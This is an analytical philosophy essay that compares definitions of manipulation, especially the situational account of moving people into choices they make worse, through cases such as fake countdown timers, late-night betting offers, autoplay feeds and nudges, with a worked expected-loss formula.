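# Manipulation as steering people into situations where they choose badly

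## What a definition of manipulation has to explain

Manipulation is a way of getting people to do what they were not at first inclined to do, without forcing them and without simply giving them good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten tactics that one person, Irving, might try on another, Tonya. For example, he might exaggerate the advantages of what he wants her to do, make her doubt her own judgement, nag her, or let her know that he will sulk if she refuses. Most people would call nearly all ten manipulative, but it is much harder to say what they have in common, and philosophers hardly tried before the late 1970s.

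There are several competing accounts of manipulation. On the trickery account, manipulators get people to adopt a faulty belief, desire or emotion. On the hidden-influence account, they influence people in ways that go unnoticed and would be hard to notice. On the bypassing account, they bypass or impair people's capacity to reason. On the situational account, which has no single author, a manipulator moves someone into a situation where they choose worse by their own standard, and succeeds because they do. This can happen without anyone saying anything false, which is the main attraction of the view but also a reason to be careful with it, since much of ordinary life consists of arranging situations for other people.

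### Between persuasion and coercion

Political theorists usually treat manipulation as one of several forms of power. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from Robert Dahl's classic definition: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Physical force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion all fit this definition. Some of these are easy to recognise. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, imagines two people who want Valerie's money. Cody says "your money or your life", while Rick, a charity worker, points out the moral reasons she has to help people in need. Cody is coercing her and Rick is persuading her, and neither is manipulating her.

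In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein treats coercion as the threat or use of force, and extends the term to an employer who will fire anyone who refuses to work on Saturdays. He points out that coerced people still have alternatives, such as paying the fine or going to jail, and that coercion is usually out in the open, because it depends on the target understanding the threat. A person who hands a wallet to an armed robber has therefore usually chosen well, since the robber made the options terrible but didn't interfere with how the person chose between them.

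Placing manipulation halfway along a scale of pressure accounts for some cases but leaves out pure trickery, which exerts no pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a case that fits the scale and does look like manipulation, in which a patient takes a drug because the doctor has made it clear that refusing would upset the doctor. The patient is unconvinced and could refuse, though doing so would be awkward.

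Manipulation also can't be everything between giving reasons and making threats. Todd's counterexample is a man who wears cologne on a date. He hopes his date will feel attracted to him without reflecting on the cologne, and few people would call him manipulative for it. Defining manipulation as deception doesn't work well either. Todd adapts a case from the philosopher Joel Rudinow, in which a man at a fork in the road sends drivers bound for Pinsk to Minsk because he earns a dollar for every car that arrives there. He has duped the drivers, but he doesn't seem to have manipulated them. Todd suspects this is because the man needs no special knowledge of the drivers and relies only on people's ordinary readiness to trust directions.

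### Which influences, and what is wrong with them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the question of which influences are manipulative (the identification question) from the question of whether and why they are wrong (the evaluation question). The two are easy to confuse because people usually use "manipulative" as an accusation.

Sunstein separates what manipulation is from whether it is wrong, because someone might manipulate a spouse out of a serious health risk and do a good thing. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) sets out a further argument for the separation, from Allen Wood. People use the word "manipulative" to explain what is wrong with something. If somebody asks what the problem with social media is, "it can be manipulative" sounds like an informative answer, but it would hardly be one if "manipulative" just meant "influencing people in a bad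 way".

The answers still constrain each other. If manipulation covers every influence except argument and coercion, and it is always wrong, then, leaving coercion aside, argument is the only permissible way to influence anyone. Hardly anyone believes this. Most philosophers make a weaker claim about manipulation's wrongness. Some hold that it is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. Others hold that it is wrong *prima facie*, meaning that it is presumed wrong but some settings cancel the presumption, as with misdirection in a game.

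Manipulation is usually said to be wrong because it harms people, damages their autonomy, or treats them as devices to operate. Harm can't be the full explanation. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. She is better off, yet it seems it would have been better if he had found another way. The case is especially awkward for the situational account. Tonya ends up choosing better by her own standard, so it is unclear how that account could count what Irving does as manipulation.

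### The choice and what surrounds it

A *choice situation* is all the circumstances in which a person makes a choice. For someone buying a mattress online, it includes the mattresses and their prices, the order in which the site lists them, how much the buyer knows about springs, and whether it is the end of a long day. *Decision quality* is how close the choice comes to the best available option. The term only has meaning relative to a stated standard, such as the buyer's own wish for something firm and cheap.

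The same buyer, facing the same mattresses at the same prices, might choose well on Saturday morning and badly at midnight, which is a change in decision quality. If a rival shop closes and the buyer picks the best of what remains, the buyer is worse off but has chosen just as well. *Changing the options* means getting someone to act by altering what they can choose, or what they must give up to choose it. Noggle calls this "situational manipulation", which is different from the situational account despite the similar name.

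Much of the recent argument concerns software. A *dark pattern* is an interface design that steers users into choices that serve the provider and that the users would probably not otherwise make. The privacy group EPIC (2026) defines it as a design feature that "manipulates and harms users", but this definition can't explain what manipulation is because it relies on the concept. A *recommender system* is software that selects and orders what each user sees, often to increase clicks or time spent.

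### Six test cases

Philosophers mostly test a definition by looking for cases it gets wrong. Jongepier and Klenk doubt how much this can prove, because intuitions about such cases may be peculiar to philosophers from rich Western societies, and instances of manipulation may share only a family resemblance rather than a common core. So a case that does not fit counts against a definition, but it takes several such cases to justify rejecting it.

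The oldest of the six cases is Rudinow's malingerer, from 1978. Smith asks the admitting officer at a psychiatric clinic to take him in. He says he has fought with his wife again and, if he isn't admitted, will get drunk, start brawling and end up in the emergency ward or in jail. The officer refuses because the clinic is already overburdened. Smith replies that he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that the officer will have to admit him. Half an hour later he is back with policemen, who say they talked him down and suggest keeping him overnight. The clinic admits him. Rudinow thought it beyond question that Smith had manipulated both the police and the admitting officer.

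Smith's manipulation of the police is easier to explain than that of the officer, because Smith gave the police a false belief. The officer believes nothing false, and Smith announced the plan in advance, so the officer was neither tricked nor influenced covertly. Noggle compares the manipulation of the police to a trick, which gets the target to pick one option while all of them remain open, and that of the officer to a trap, which closes options off. His earlier paper *Manipulative Actions* describes Rudinow's idea as one person manoeuvring another into a situation with very limited options. This resembles the situational account, except that the officer may well be making the best choice left, in which case the quality of the decision hasn't dropped.

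A false countdown timer is easy to classify as manipulation, but it is harder to explain why it is. A shop's website shows a clock counting down to the end of an offer that will not end. In May 2026 Britain's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), announced a settlement with the mattress firm Emma Sleep, which had admitted breaking consumer law with misleading timers and false "high demand" messages. The judge in *Competition and Markets Authority v Emma Matratzen GmbH & Ors* used the phrase "urgency messaging". The CMA worried that such claims could mislead shoppers and also pressure them into rushed purchases, which are two different mechanisms. A truthful clock would hurry people just as much, yet there is nothing wrong with it if the wrong lies in the false belief. If the wrong lies in the hurry, the falsehood matters much less than the law has made it matter in this case.

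Suppose a betting app sends a customer a bonus offer at 2 a.m., after a run of losses. The offer is real and its terms are accurate, so the case involves no falsehood. The app has chosen only when to send it. The customer can read the offer, understand it and ignore it, and strictly speaking has one more option than before.

The case is invented, but similar accusations are before the courts. In *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed in Massachusetts in March, Daniel Arroyo alleges that DraftKings and FanDuel target gamblers when they are "most susceptible, like late at night or after a big loss". Front Office Sports (2026) summarised the claim as saying that the companies "coerce" users, but an offer threatens nobody, so it isn't coercion by Sunstein's definition. Promotional offers are common. NCL (2025), a consumer group, collected more than 100 push notifications from betting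 apps over four weeks, and half of them carried promotions such as bonus bets.

There is some evidence that messages like these change behaviour. Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026), in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, randomly assigned regular Australian bettors either to opt out of all direct marketing or to keep receiving it. Over two weeks, the 96 who opted out reported 23% fewer bets and 39% less spending than the 131 who did not. These figures may overstate the effect, because the researchers excluded another 151 people who never sent proof of opting out, and those who remained may have been more determined. The experiment also compared marketing with no marketing, so it doesn't show whether the hour or the losing streak makes any difference. The trickery account has trouble explaining what is wrong with the offer, because nothing in it is false. A defender of the hidden-influence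 account could reply that the reason for the timing is hidden, even though the message is not.

A child who nags for ice cream hides nothing. The parents know what the child wants and how the child means to get it, and the nagging works anyway. Noggle treats this as a paradigm case of manipulation and as a serious problem for anyone who defines manipulation as covert influence. It is also hard to say what kind of influence nagging is, because two different cases can look the same to an observer. Parents who decide that ten minutes of quiet is worth an ice cream have made a sensible trade, and the child has only changed their options, but parents who give in against their own better judgement have chosen badly.

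Another case is the endless autoplay feed, in which a recommender system picks each successive video. Sunstein's list of puzzle cases starts with a platform that personalises its feed to maximise engagement, and some of whose users seem to become addicted. In February 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) named infinite scroll and autoplay among features that shift users' brains into "autopilot mode", and in July Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reported similar action against Meta. The TikTok finding is preliminary, and part of it is that the company failed to assess the risks properly, which falls well short of a finding of manipulation.

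Almost everybody finds the feed hard to stop using. It contains no false claim about itself. If the software tried many variations and kept whichever held people longest, it is possible that no engineer decided to exploit anyone. And the user hardly makes a choice that we could assess, since they mostly fail to stop.

Last, a cafeteria manager puts the healthy food at eye level, hoping that customers will take more of it. This is the standard example of a *nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's term for a subtle, non-coercive influence that is supposed to get people to choose better. Something has to go at eye level, but that doesn't show, as some defenders claim, that the nudge can't be manipulative. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man on a packed subway train, where bumping into people is unavoidable, who uses the crush to shove a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.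 Still, many people see nothing wrong with the cafeteria. If the shelf works on customers who never notice it, it seems to count as manipulative on the hidden-influence account, and it may on the bypassing account too. On the situational account, the manager isn't manipulating customers as long as they choose better by their own standards, but a manager who used the same shelf to sell them cake they would regret would be. It is open to argument whether the same technique should count as manipulation only when it leads people to choose worse.

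### Where the accounts part

Four disagreements underlie these cases. One is a factual disagreement about whether situations change how *well* people choose or only what they choose. If tired people who have just lost money choose about as well as they do at noon, the 2 a.m. offer is a problem for the situational account.

A definition of manipulation also has to explain the standard by which a choice counts as bad. A bettor may really want a bonus at 2 a.m. and regret taking it by breakfast, so if we use the bettor's own standard, we have to decide which of these attitudes reflects it. Using an outsider's standard avoids that problem, but then anyone who disapproves of gambling can call every bet a mistake.

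People also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent. The shop used its false timer deliberately, but the child may have no real plan, and perhaps nobody behind the feed meant users to lose their evenings. A definition must either allow manipulation without intent or exclude some of these cases.

Experiments can help with the remaining disagreement, which is over which mechanism influences people in practice. If shoppers bought as many mattresses when the countdown clock was truthful as when it was false, time pressure would explain most of the sales. If sales fell once shoppers knew the offer would still be there tomorrow, the sales had depended on the false belief.

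## The situational account: moving people to where they choose worse

The idea that people manipulate each other by changing circumstances is about fifty years old, and at first had little to do with how well people choose. In 1973 the sociologists Donald Warwick and Herbert Kelman distinguished "environmental" manipulation, which changes a person's surroundings, from "psychic" manipulation, which works on the person's mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their work influenced Faden, Beauchamp and King, who made a similar distinction in their 1986 book on informed consent. That same year the political scientist William Riker published *The Art of Political Manipulation*, a collection of case studies in what he called "heresthetic", or "structuring the world so you can win".

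### Changing what people can choose

In one of Riker's cases, which Noggle retells, an aviation club had to decide which planes to lease, and the chairperson arranged the votes so that his own favourite would win. To see how this can work, suppose there are three planes and three equal groups of members. One group ranks the planes A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two thirds of the members then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If the club votes on A against B and puts the winner up against C, plane C wins. If it starts with B against C and puts the winner up against A, plane A wins. The order of the votes can therefore decide the result without anyone lying, even if every member votes for the plane they prefer in each round.

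Riker saw nothing wrong with this, because no order of voting would have been neutral. Noggle finds the argument weaker when Riker extends it to gerrymandering, which means drawing electoral districts so that the other party wins fewer seats. Some maps are fairer than others, even if no single map is correct.

Most tactics of this kind don't make people choose worse. Opponents of a bill sometimes attach a "wrecking amendment", a clause so unpleasant that the bill's supporters abandon it, but those supporters may be right to vote the amended bill down. Gerrymandering can work without changing anyone's vote. Noggle concludes that these tactics limit autonomy by closing off options that people might have chosen, whereas psychological manipulation interferes while people are deciding.

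The political theorist Andrew Sabl describes politicians' teams that release a huge amount of information and then offer a slanted way of interpreting it. Most voters can't follow the procedural detail and have little reason to learn it, so they judge the manoeuvre badly.

Philosophers have usually distinguished the two kinds of manipulation by whether they change the outside world or the mind. Claudia Mills, for example, contrasts changes to the external features of a choice with changes to its internal ones, and reserves the word "manipulation" for some of the internal changes. The encyclopedia objects that this sorts cases strangely. Irving changes Tonya's external situation when he threatens to end their friendship, while Shakespeare's Iago works on Othello's mind when he plants a handkerchief to make him jealous. Yet the threat seems at least as direct an interference as the handkerchief.

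Zardiashvili (2024), in *Power and dignity*, illustrates a similar contrast with a teacher who wants students to come to class in person during a pandemic. The teacher can change the students' options by bringing a chocolate cake or by marking everyone who stays home as absent. The teacher can also change how students see their options by falsely claiming that the university requires attendance. A teacher could instead leave the students' options and beliefs alone and pass round a sign-up sheet at the end of a three-hour exam, when they would sign almost anything. The narrower situational account is about cases like this last one.

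### Weakness, tiredness and vulnerable moments

Rudinow's 1978 paper contains an early form of the narrower idea. He began with three means of manipulation: deception, pressure, and "playing upon a supposed weakness" of the target. He dropped pressure from the list after noticing that it seems manipulative only when the manipulator aims it at a weakness that will make the target unable to resist. Because the weakness is "supposed", Rudinow's test depends on what the manipulator believes about the target. He was also thinking mainly of weaknesses that the target already has.

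A manipulator might also produce the weakness. Michael Cholbi argued in 2014 that this could happen through *ego depletion*, a hypothesized process in which using willpower drains a limited supply of it. People with depleted willpower may form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. *Draining the Will to Make the Sale* (2017) applies the idea to marketing, and argues that wearing customers down is impermissible for the same reason as spiking someone's drink to impair their judgement. The comparison suits the situational account because a person who spikes a drink need not say anything false or take away any options.

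The psychology is weaker than the analogy. Chislenko, who thinks the ethical questions are worth pursuing anyway, acknowledges doubts about whether ego depletion replicates. *Manipulation, character, and ego depletion*, a reply to Cholbi, raises a conceptual problem as well. It grants that depletion may matter in a manipulated environment, but objects that the experiments did not control for what participants judged best, all things considered. If a tired dieter decides that the cake is worth it today, and still thinks so tomorrow, tiredness has changed the choice without making it worse.

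The legal literature comes closest to a measure of choosing badly. Calo's *Digital Market Manipulation* (2014) starts from two 1999 articles in which Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar argued that companies will exploit customers' predictable irrationality, for instance by charging $9.99 because it looks closer to $9 than to $10. Calo describes this as "nudging for profit". Hanson and Kysar thought competition would encourage it, since a firm that refrained could lose out to one that didn't.

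Calo adds that firms can now find the moments when a particular customer is weak. *Making Vulnerability* (Tseng, 2025) recounts the outrage over a 2013 study by the marketing firm PHD, which claimed that women feel less attractive on Monday mornings and advised advertisers to reach them at these "prime vulnerability moments". Calo imagines more personal versions. If a man is trying to stop snacking, a doughnut shop might text him at exactly the time he is least likely to resist. A firm might count the decisions a customer has made on her phone that day and approach her when she is most worn out.

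Shops have long put sweets by the till, so Calo has to explain how the text message is different. He bases his case on irrationality rather than autonomy, because philosophers disagree about what autonomy is and not every impulse purchase threatens it. He takes irrationality in the behavioural economists' sense, as a measurable departure from what would serve a person's own interest. A consumer is vulnerable when they are likely to act irrationally in this sense. Anyone can be vulnerable briefly under the right conditions, for example when a trusted source tells them after a long day at work that something is about to sell out.

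Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, treat vulnerability as something a business can design for. They use the philosopher Joel Anderson's definition, that people are vulnerable to the extent that they can't prevent things that would undermine what they themselves consider important. They also distinguish "dispositional" vulnerability, which is a potential, from "occurrent" vulnerability, which has shown itself. They argue that everybody is dispositionally vulnerable in digital markets, though to different degrees and to different things. For example, one person gives in when an app shows what their friends have done, and another clicks whichever button stands out.

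Software makes this a matter of design because it collects data on its users, can be changed at any time, and can differ from one user to the next. A company can run two versions of a screen, keep the one that sells more, and start again. It doesn't need a theory of anyone's weaknesses. Helberger and colleagues give the example of Pokémon Go, a game in which players walk around the real world to collect creatures, some of which hatch from eggs. Niantic, the developer, sells the incubators that hatch the eggs and decides what the eggs contain. It can vary the contents, watch how incubator sales respond, and then announce a limited-time event with a bulk discount. Higher sales would not show that players choose worse by their own standards, since a keen collector may be glad to pay.

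The idea has since entered European policy debates. According to the legal website Transformative Private Law, the European consumer organisation BEUC has defined digital vulnerability as a universal susceptibility to having one's decision-making distorted. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) is more cautious, keeping the "average consumer" as the legal standard but treating the situational side of digital vulnerability as a point for clarification.

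### Stating the account exactly

None of these writers gives a formula for the idea, so the one below is a reconstruction. It adds a condition about who profits to Calo's concern with departures from a person's own interest.

Let *O* be the options open to a person, *u* the value of each option by the person's own standard, and *s* the choice situation. The loss in situation *s* is:

*L(s)* = the highest *u* in *O* − the expected *u* of what the person chooses in *s*

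"Expected" means the average weighted by probability, since the same person might not choose the same thing every time. The loss is zero if the person is certain to pick the best option available, and it grows as mistakes become more likely or more serious. An influencer who moves someone from situation *s0* to situation *s1* manipulates them if *L(s1)* is greater than *L(s0)* and the influencer's gain depends on that increase.

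We can check the condition about gain by imagining that the person entered *s1* but kept choosing as well as in *s0*. If the influencer would have gained just as much, the gain did not depend on the loss. The condition doesn't require the influencer to have planned anything, and the formula leaves open how to find out what a person's own standard is. Both points are disputed.

The formula measures a choice against the best option available, so *L* is usually zero for someone who hands a robber their wallet. It is also zero for the admitting officer in Rudinow's malingerer case, if admitting Smith was the best option left. On this definition, Smith manipulated the police but not the officer, and most of Riker's politicians did not manipulate anyone.

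A defender can say that Smith did something else to the officer, such as gaming the clinic's rules. Noggle considers a similar idea, that situational manipulation may be a kind of power grab that exploits rules meant for another purpose. This reply is reasonable, but most English speakers would probably agree with Rudinow that Smith manipulated both.

### The 2 a.m. offer in numbers

Suppose a betting app sends a user a bonus offer at 2 a.m. In this example, with invented figures, accepting leaves the user 20 worse off by their own standard and declining makes no difference, so the best choice is to decline. The user accepts 5% of such offers when calm, but 40% late at night after a run of losses. The expected loss per offer is therefore 0.05 × 20 = 1 when calm and 0.40 × 20 = 8 at night.

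The terms of the offer are the same in both cases. If the firm earns a fixed amount from each acceptance, it earns eight times as much per offer by sending it at night. All the extra money comes from acceptances that the user would not have made when calm, so this is manipulation under the definition above. Real acceptance rates may differ much less, and measuring the difference would take experiments on fatigue and arousal.

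Regulators sometimes try to move people into situations where they choose better. The British government's *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm* mentions gambling rules that make new casino members wait before their first visit, or that cap deposits to discourage impulse gambling at vulnerable moments. These rules are mainly meant to have people decide when they are calmer, though they also change the options a little by making gambling slightly harder.

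Now suppose the firm leaves the timing alone and offers a real discount, so the user is 1 better off by accepting. Suppose also that acceptance again rises from 5% to 40%. Accepting is now the best choice, and the user gains 0.40 on average, so the expected loss is 1 − 0.40 = 0.6, less than the original 1. The firm sells as much as it did with the 2 a.m. offer, but its customers choose better than they did before the discount.

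A more generous discount raises the expected loss from 1 to 3. If accepting is worth 5, a user who accepts 40% of the time gets 2 on average, which is 3 less than they could have had. The loss is higher because users now turn down something good 60% of the time. Nobody would call this manipulation, and the condition about gain rules it out. The firm loses sales when people refuse, so it would earn more if they chose better. Without that condition, every generous offer that people overlook would count as manipulation.

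### Hot and cold modes

The nearest economic model is in Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004). A person begins each period in a *cold* mode, in which they weigh all the consequences of their actions, including future ones. They then choose how to live for that period, for example by going to places where people use the drug, avoiding those places, or entering rehabilitation. This choice and their history of use determine how likely they are to meet a cue that puts them into a *hot* mode, in which they take the drug whether or not they really want to. Heavy past use makes a cue more likely to have this effect.

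The 2 a.m. offer fits the model if the bettor accepts only in the hot mode. The bettor has a 5% chance of entering that mode when calm and a 40% chance late at night, and each decision made in it costs 20. In the model, people meet cues in surroundings they have chosen. The situational account adds someone who supplies the cues and profits from them.

The addicts in Bernheim and Rangel's model also know their own weakness and plan around it. Someone who doesn't trust themselves in a casino can stay away from casinos, but a message on their phone gets round that plan by reaching them at home. This may be part of why Calo's doughnut text bothers people more than the sweets by the till.

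The model is a large simplification, since real people are rarely entirely in one mode or the other. A tired bettor can still read the terms of an offer and turn it down, as the bettor in the example does 60% of the time. Bernheim and Rangel also assume that the cold mode shows what a person truly prefers, and this assumption decides whose standard *u* is.

### Misleading someone with true results

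An influencer can also make someone choose worse by telling them the truth. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B. They believe A pays 1 per round and B pays 2, but A actually pays 1/2 on average and B pays 2/3. They overestimate both options but rank them correctly, so they choose B and their loss is zero.

Someone who earns a commission on A now shows them a long run of genuine results from B, and none from A. Their estimate of B falls towards 2/3. They still believe that A pays 1, so they switch to A and lose 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 per round. They now choose worse, even though their beliefs are more accurate overall.

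How much they lose depends on how quickly they learn about A. Suppose they give each of their original beliefs the same weight as a single result, and they see 20 results from B averaging 2/3. Their estimate of B is then (2 + 20 × 2/3) ÷ 21, or about 0.73. They try A twice and get 1/2 each time, so their estimate of A falls from 1 to 0.75 and then to about 0.67. Because that is below 0.73, they go back to B, having lost only 1/3 in total.

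The damage is small because the person finds out about A by choosing it. With a mortgage or a pension, though, people choose once and may not see the result for decades. A salesman who shows them accurate figures for a rival's bad years but not his own could do lasting harm without saying anything false. A journalist who publishes the same figures might cause the same mistakes, but wouldn't be manipulating anyone on this definition unless the journalist gained from those mistakes.

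### Bad news, exams and bars

Many respectable people put others into situations where they choose worse. A doctor who tells a patient that a scan has found cancer may leave the patient unable to think straight for days. If *any* rise in the loss counted as manipulation, the doctor would be manipulating the patient. But the doctor gains nothing from the patient's bad decisions and would usually prefer good ones. The case is different if the doctor owns a clinic and gets the patient to sign up for an expensive treatment before the patient leaves the room.

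Timed exams are a slightly harder case. Students under time pressure make mistakes they would have corrected with another hour, and an exam on which nobody made mistakes would be useless to the examiner. But the examiner wants to find out who knows the material, and doesn't benefit when a particular student makes a mistake. An exam board that shortened the test to sell more resits would profit from those mistakes, and it doesn't seem far-fetched to call that board manipulative.

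Speed chess is a better counterexample than exams. When a player is short of time, a good opponent complicates the position, hoping for a blunder. The loss rises and the opponent wins because of it, so the definition is satisfied. Both players agreed to the clock, but the definition doesn't mention consent, and adding it would cause trouble elsewhere, since people also agree to the terms of betting apps. It is probably better to accept that the opponent manipulates the player in a way the game allows. Most people already take this view of bluffing in poker. Accepting it makes "manipulation" a less damning word than it usually is.

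Bars are the most serious of the three cases because they sell alcohol, which makes people worse at deciding whether to buy more. Suppose a customer would want three drinks by their own standard but buys five. The bar has gained from two drinks that the customer bought only because their judgement was worse. Under the definition, this is manipulation to some extent.

The best reply is that the account should come in degrees. If every customer stopped after drinking as much as they really wanted, a bar would still sell three fifths of the drinks. In the betting example, by contrast, 35 of every 40 night-time acceptances would disappear if the user chose as well as when calm. Bernheim and Rangel's model supplies another part of the answer, which is that people usually decide to go to a bar while sober, knowing roughly what will happen, and their own standard may include getting a bit drunk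 with friends. That defence doesn't cover a barman who keeps refilling glasses without asking.

So the condition about gain rules out many of the cases that made the account too broad. The account still counts a range of ordinary commercial practices as slightly manipulative, so it doesn't draw a sharp line between selling and manipulating. Calo admits that tailoring can be good for customers, as when a hotel remembers that a guest needs a hypoallergenic pillow, but he doubts that every use of such knowledge benefits both sides.

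### Compared with what?

The definition compares *s1* with *s0*, but it is often unclear what *s0* should be, and the verdict can depend on that choice. Suppose the betting firm sends its original bad offer at noon, when the user is calm. If *s0* is a day without an offer, the loss in *s0* is zero because the user has nothing to accept, and sending the offer raises it to 1. Accepting is always a mistake for this user, so the firm's whole profit depends on that loss, and by the definition the firm manipulates a calm adult simply by offering a poor deal. If *s0* is instead the same offer sent at noon, the noon offer does not raise the loss, and the 2 a.m. offer raises it by 7.

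Normal conditions are a poor baseline. For a night-shift worker, 2 a.m. is a normal time to be awake and betting. Worse, an app that kept its users agitated all day would make agitation normal, and could then exploit it without raising the loss above the baseline.

Some people will object that the comparison is arbitrary because there is no neutral baseline. Riker made much the same defence of the aviation club's chairperson, and the encyclopedia's example of the crowded subway train is a good answer to both. An app has to send its offer at some hour, but it doesn't have to pick the hour at which people choose worst.

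This suggests that a better baseline is the other ways the influencer could easily have presented the same options to the same person. We would then compare the 2 a.m. offer with the noon offer. Offering a bad deal at noon isn't manipulation, though it may be wrong for other reasons. This baseline also works when someone has to choose under bad conditions. A hospital that needs to ask a grieving family about organ donation can't wait a month until they are calmer, but it can choose a quiet room and give them as much time as possible.

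"Readily" is vague, and firms will exploit that. The betting company can't rule out noon as a real alternative just because it would earn much less then, since the missing money is exactly the money it makes from people's mistakes. If that loss counted, any manipulator could plead that honesty was too expensive. Genuine costs, such as paying staff to answer questions at another hour, can count, but it is hard to say in general how much of them an influencer should bear.

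### Waiting for a bad state and creating one

Someone can take advantage of a bad moment without causing it. The betting app waited for 2 a.m., and the advertisers in PHD's study would have waited for Monday morning. *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) cites a report that Facebook allowed advertisers to target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure", feelings the advertisers hadn't necessarily caused.

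An influencer who only waits for a moment when someone will choose worse can still manipulate them on the situational account, because a choice situation includes the timing of the choice. A firm that decides when to make an offer also decides what state the person will be in when they consider it, even if the firm didn't cause that state. The formula gives the same loss of 8 whether the user was already losing that night or the firm arranged for it.

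Calo nevertheless thinks that the case for legal intervention is stronger when a firm deliberately makes a consumer vulnerable than when it takes advantage of someone who already is. One good reason to agree is that someone who spikes a drink wrongs the drinker even before presenting a contract. Another is that a firm that can make consumers vulnerable doesn't have to wait for moments when they happen to be.

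Suppose our bettor has one bad night in ten. A firm that makes an offer only on that night causes an expected loss of 8 over the ten nights. A firm that makes an offer every night, regardless of the bettor's state, causes nine losses of 1 and one of 8, or 17 in total. A firm that creates the bad state and makes an offer every night causes a loss of 80. Waiting for the bad night does as much harm per offer as creating the bad state, and much more than making offers indiscriminately, but creating the state does by far the most harm over time.

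These totals are for one person, but a firm that follows millions of people can always find somebody who is having a bad night. Martin (2022), in *Manipulation, Privacy, & Choice*, argues that the law should intervene even earlier, when a firm merely knows people's weaknesses and has access to their decisions. Her proposed regulation would align such a firm's interests with those of the people it could manipulate. This would help with dispositional vulnerability, where nothing has happened yet. But a firm that never uses what it knows hasn't raised anyone's loss, so on the situational account it isn't manipulating, even if regulating it would be sensible.

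It can be hard to tell whether a company waited for a situation in which the user would choose badly or created it. The betting company did not choose the hour, but it ran the games in which the user lost money. Helberger and colleagues describe apps that build up trust over months, learn from the user's behaviour, and gain the means to exploit that trust later. By the time such an app makes its offer, it has been part of the user's situation for so long that there may be no sensible way to tell how much of the user's state it produced.

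### Whether the account swallows deception

A choice situation includes the information a person has, so someone who adds false information can raise the loss in the same way as someone who waits until 2 a.m. The fake countdown timer easily fits the definition, because it makes shoppers buy things they would have done better to leave, and the shop profits. The situational account may therefore seem to have just absorbed the trickery account under a new name. It is even closer to Noggle's Mistake Account, on which all manipulation induces a mistake.

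Some overlap with lying is acceptable, since any definition of manipulation should cover Iago. The account also doesn't cover every lie. A lie that leads someone to choose better, or that makes no difference to what they choose, doesn't raise the loss. But the account may cover some lies that it shouldn't. The man who is paid a dollar for each car he sends to Minsk makes drivers choose the wrong road, and he earns the dollar because they choose it. By the definition he manipulates them, but Todd thought that he merely duped them. A defender has to say that Todd's intuition is mistaken, or that lying to strangers at a crossroads is a crude sort of manipulation. Neither answer is very satisfying, although few people have strong intuitions about this case.

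A more useful reply is to keep the broad definition and separate the causes of the loss. Suppose the timer raises a shopper's expected loss from 1 to 6, and correcting the false belief while leaving the shopper hurried lowers it to 3. Then 3 of the 5 points of increase come from the false belief, and the other 2 come from the hurry. An experiment could estimate the real figures. If correcting the false belief always removed the whole increase, the situational account would add nothing to the trickery account in practice.

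This test gives different results for the two worked examples. The bettor at 2 a.m. need not have any false belief about the offer, so there may be nothing to correct. The person choosing between A and B falsely believes that A pays 1, and telling them the truth about A would remove the loss. Defenders of the trickery account can therefore say that their account covers this example, because the influencer got the person to believe that A was better than B without saying anything false.

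## Manipulation as deception, hidden influence or induced mistake

### From lies to bad reasons

Philosophers who define manipulation as some kind of trickery disagree mostly about how much it covers besides lying. The political theorist Robert Goodin gave one of the narrowest definitions in his 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics*. He described manipulation as power exercised deceptively and against the "putative will" of its targets, meaning whatever they would have decided if nobody had interfered. As Noggle explains, interference must therefore both deceive people and turn them away from what they were going to do to count as manipulation. A candidate who conceals an unpopular plan until after the election manipulates the voters who would otherwise have chosen someone else.

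Goodin's second condition is about what people would have done, not how well they would have chosen. Suppose a man lies to his brother about a lung scan to get him to stop smoking. The brother has wanted to quit for years but was going to carry on. By Goodin's test this is manipulation, because he would otherwise have kept smoking. On the situational account it isn't, because he ends up choosing better by his own standard.

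The hidden-influence account doesn't require deception. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who gave the best-known version in 2019, define manipulation as influence that people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear it has a 90% survival rate than if they hear it has a 10% fatality rate. Both figures are true, and a patient may not realize that the wording affected their choice.

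Two other writers think the manipulator hides the purpose of the influence. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield holds that they use methods that "obscure and render deniable" what they intend. On these views, the influence itself can be open. If a man praises a colleague loudly in front of the boss because he wants her transferred to another office, she hears the praise but doesn't know why he is giving it.

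The broadest definitions are about what the manipulator adds to the target's thinking. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. A year later, Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* went beyond reasons to three "levers" that a manipulator can operate, belief, desire and emotion, each with its own ideals. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters. In Noggle's view, a person acts manipulatively when they try to make someone fall further short of these ideals.

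In one of the paper's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may soon lay people off, hoping that anxiety will make her easier to bully into visiting his family. Nothing he tells her is false or new to her. A defender of the situational account could use the same example.

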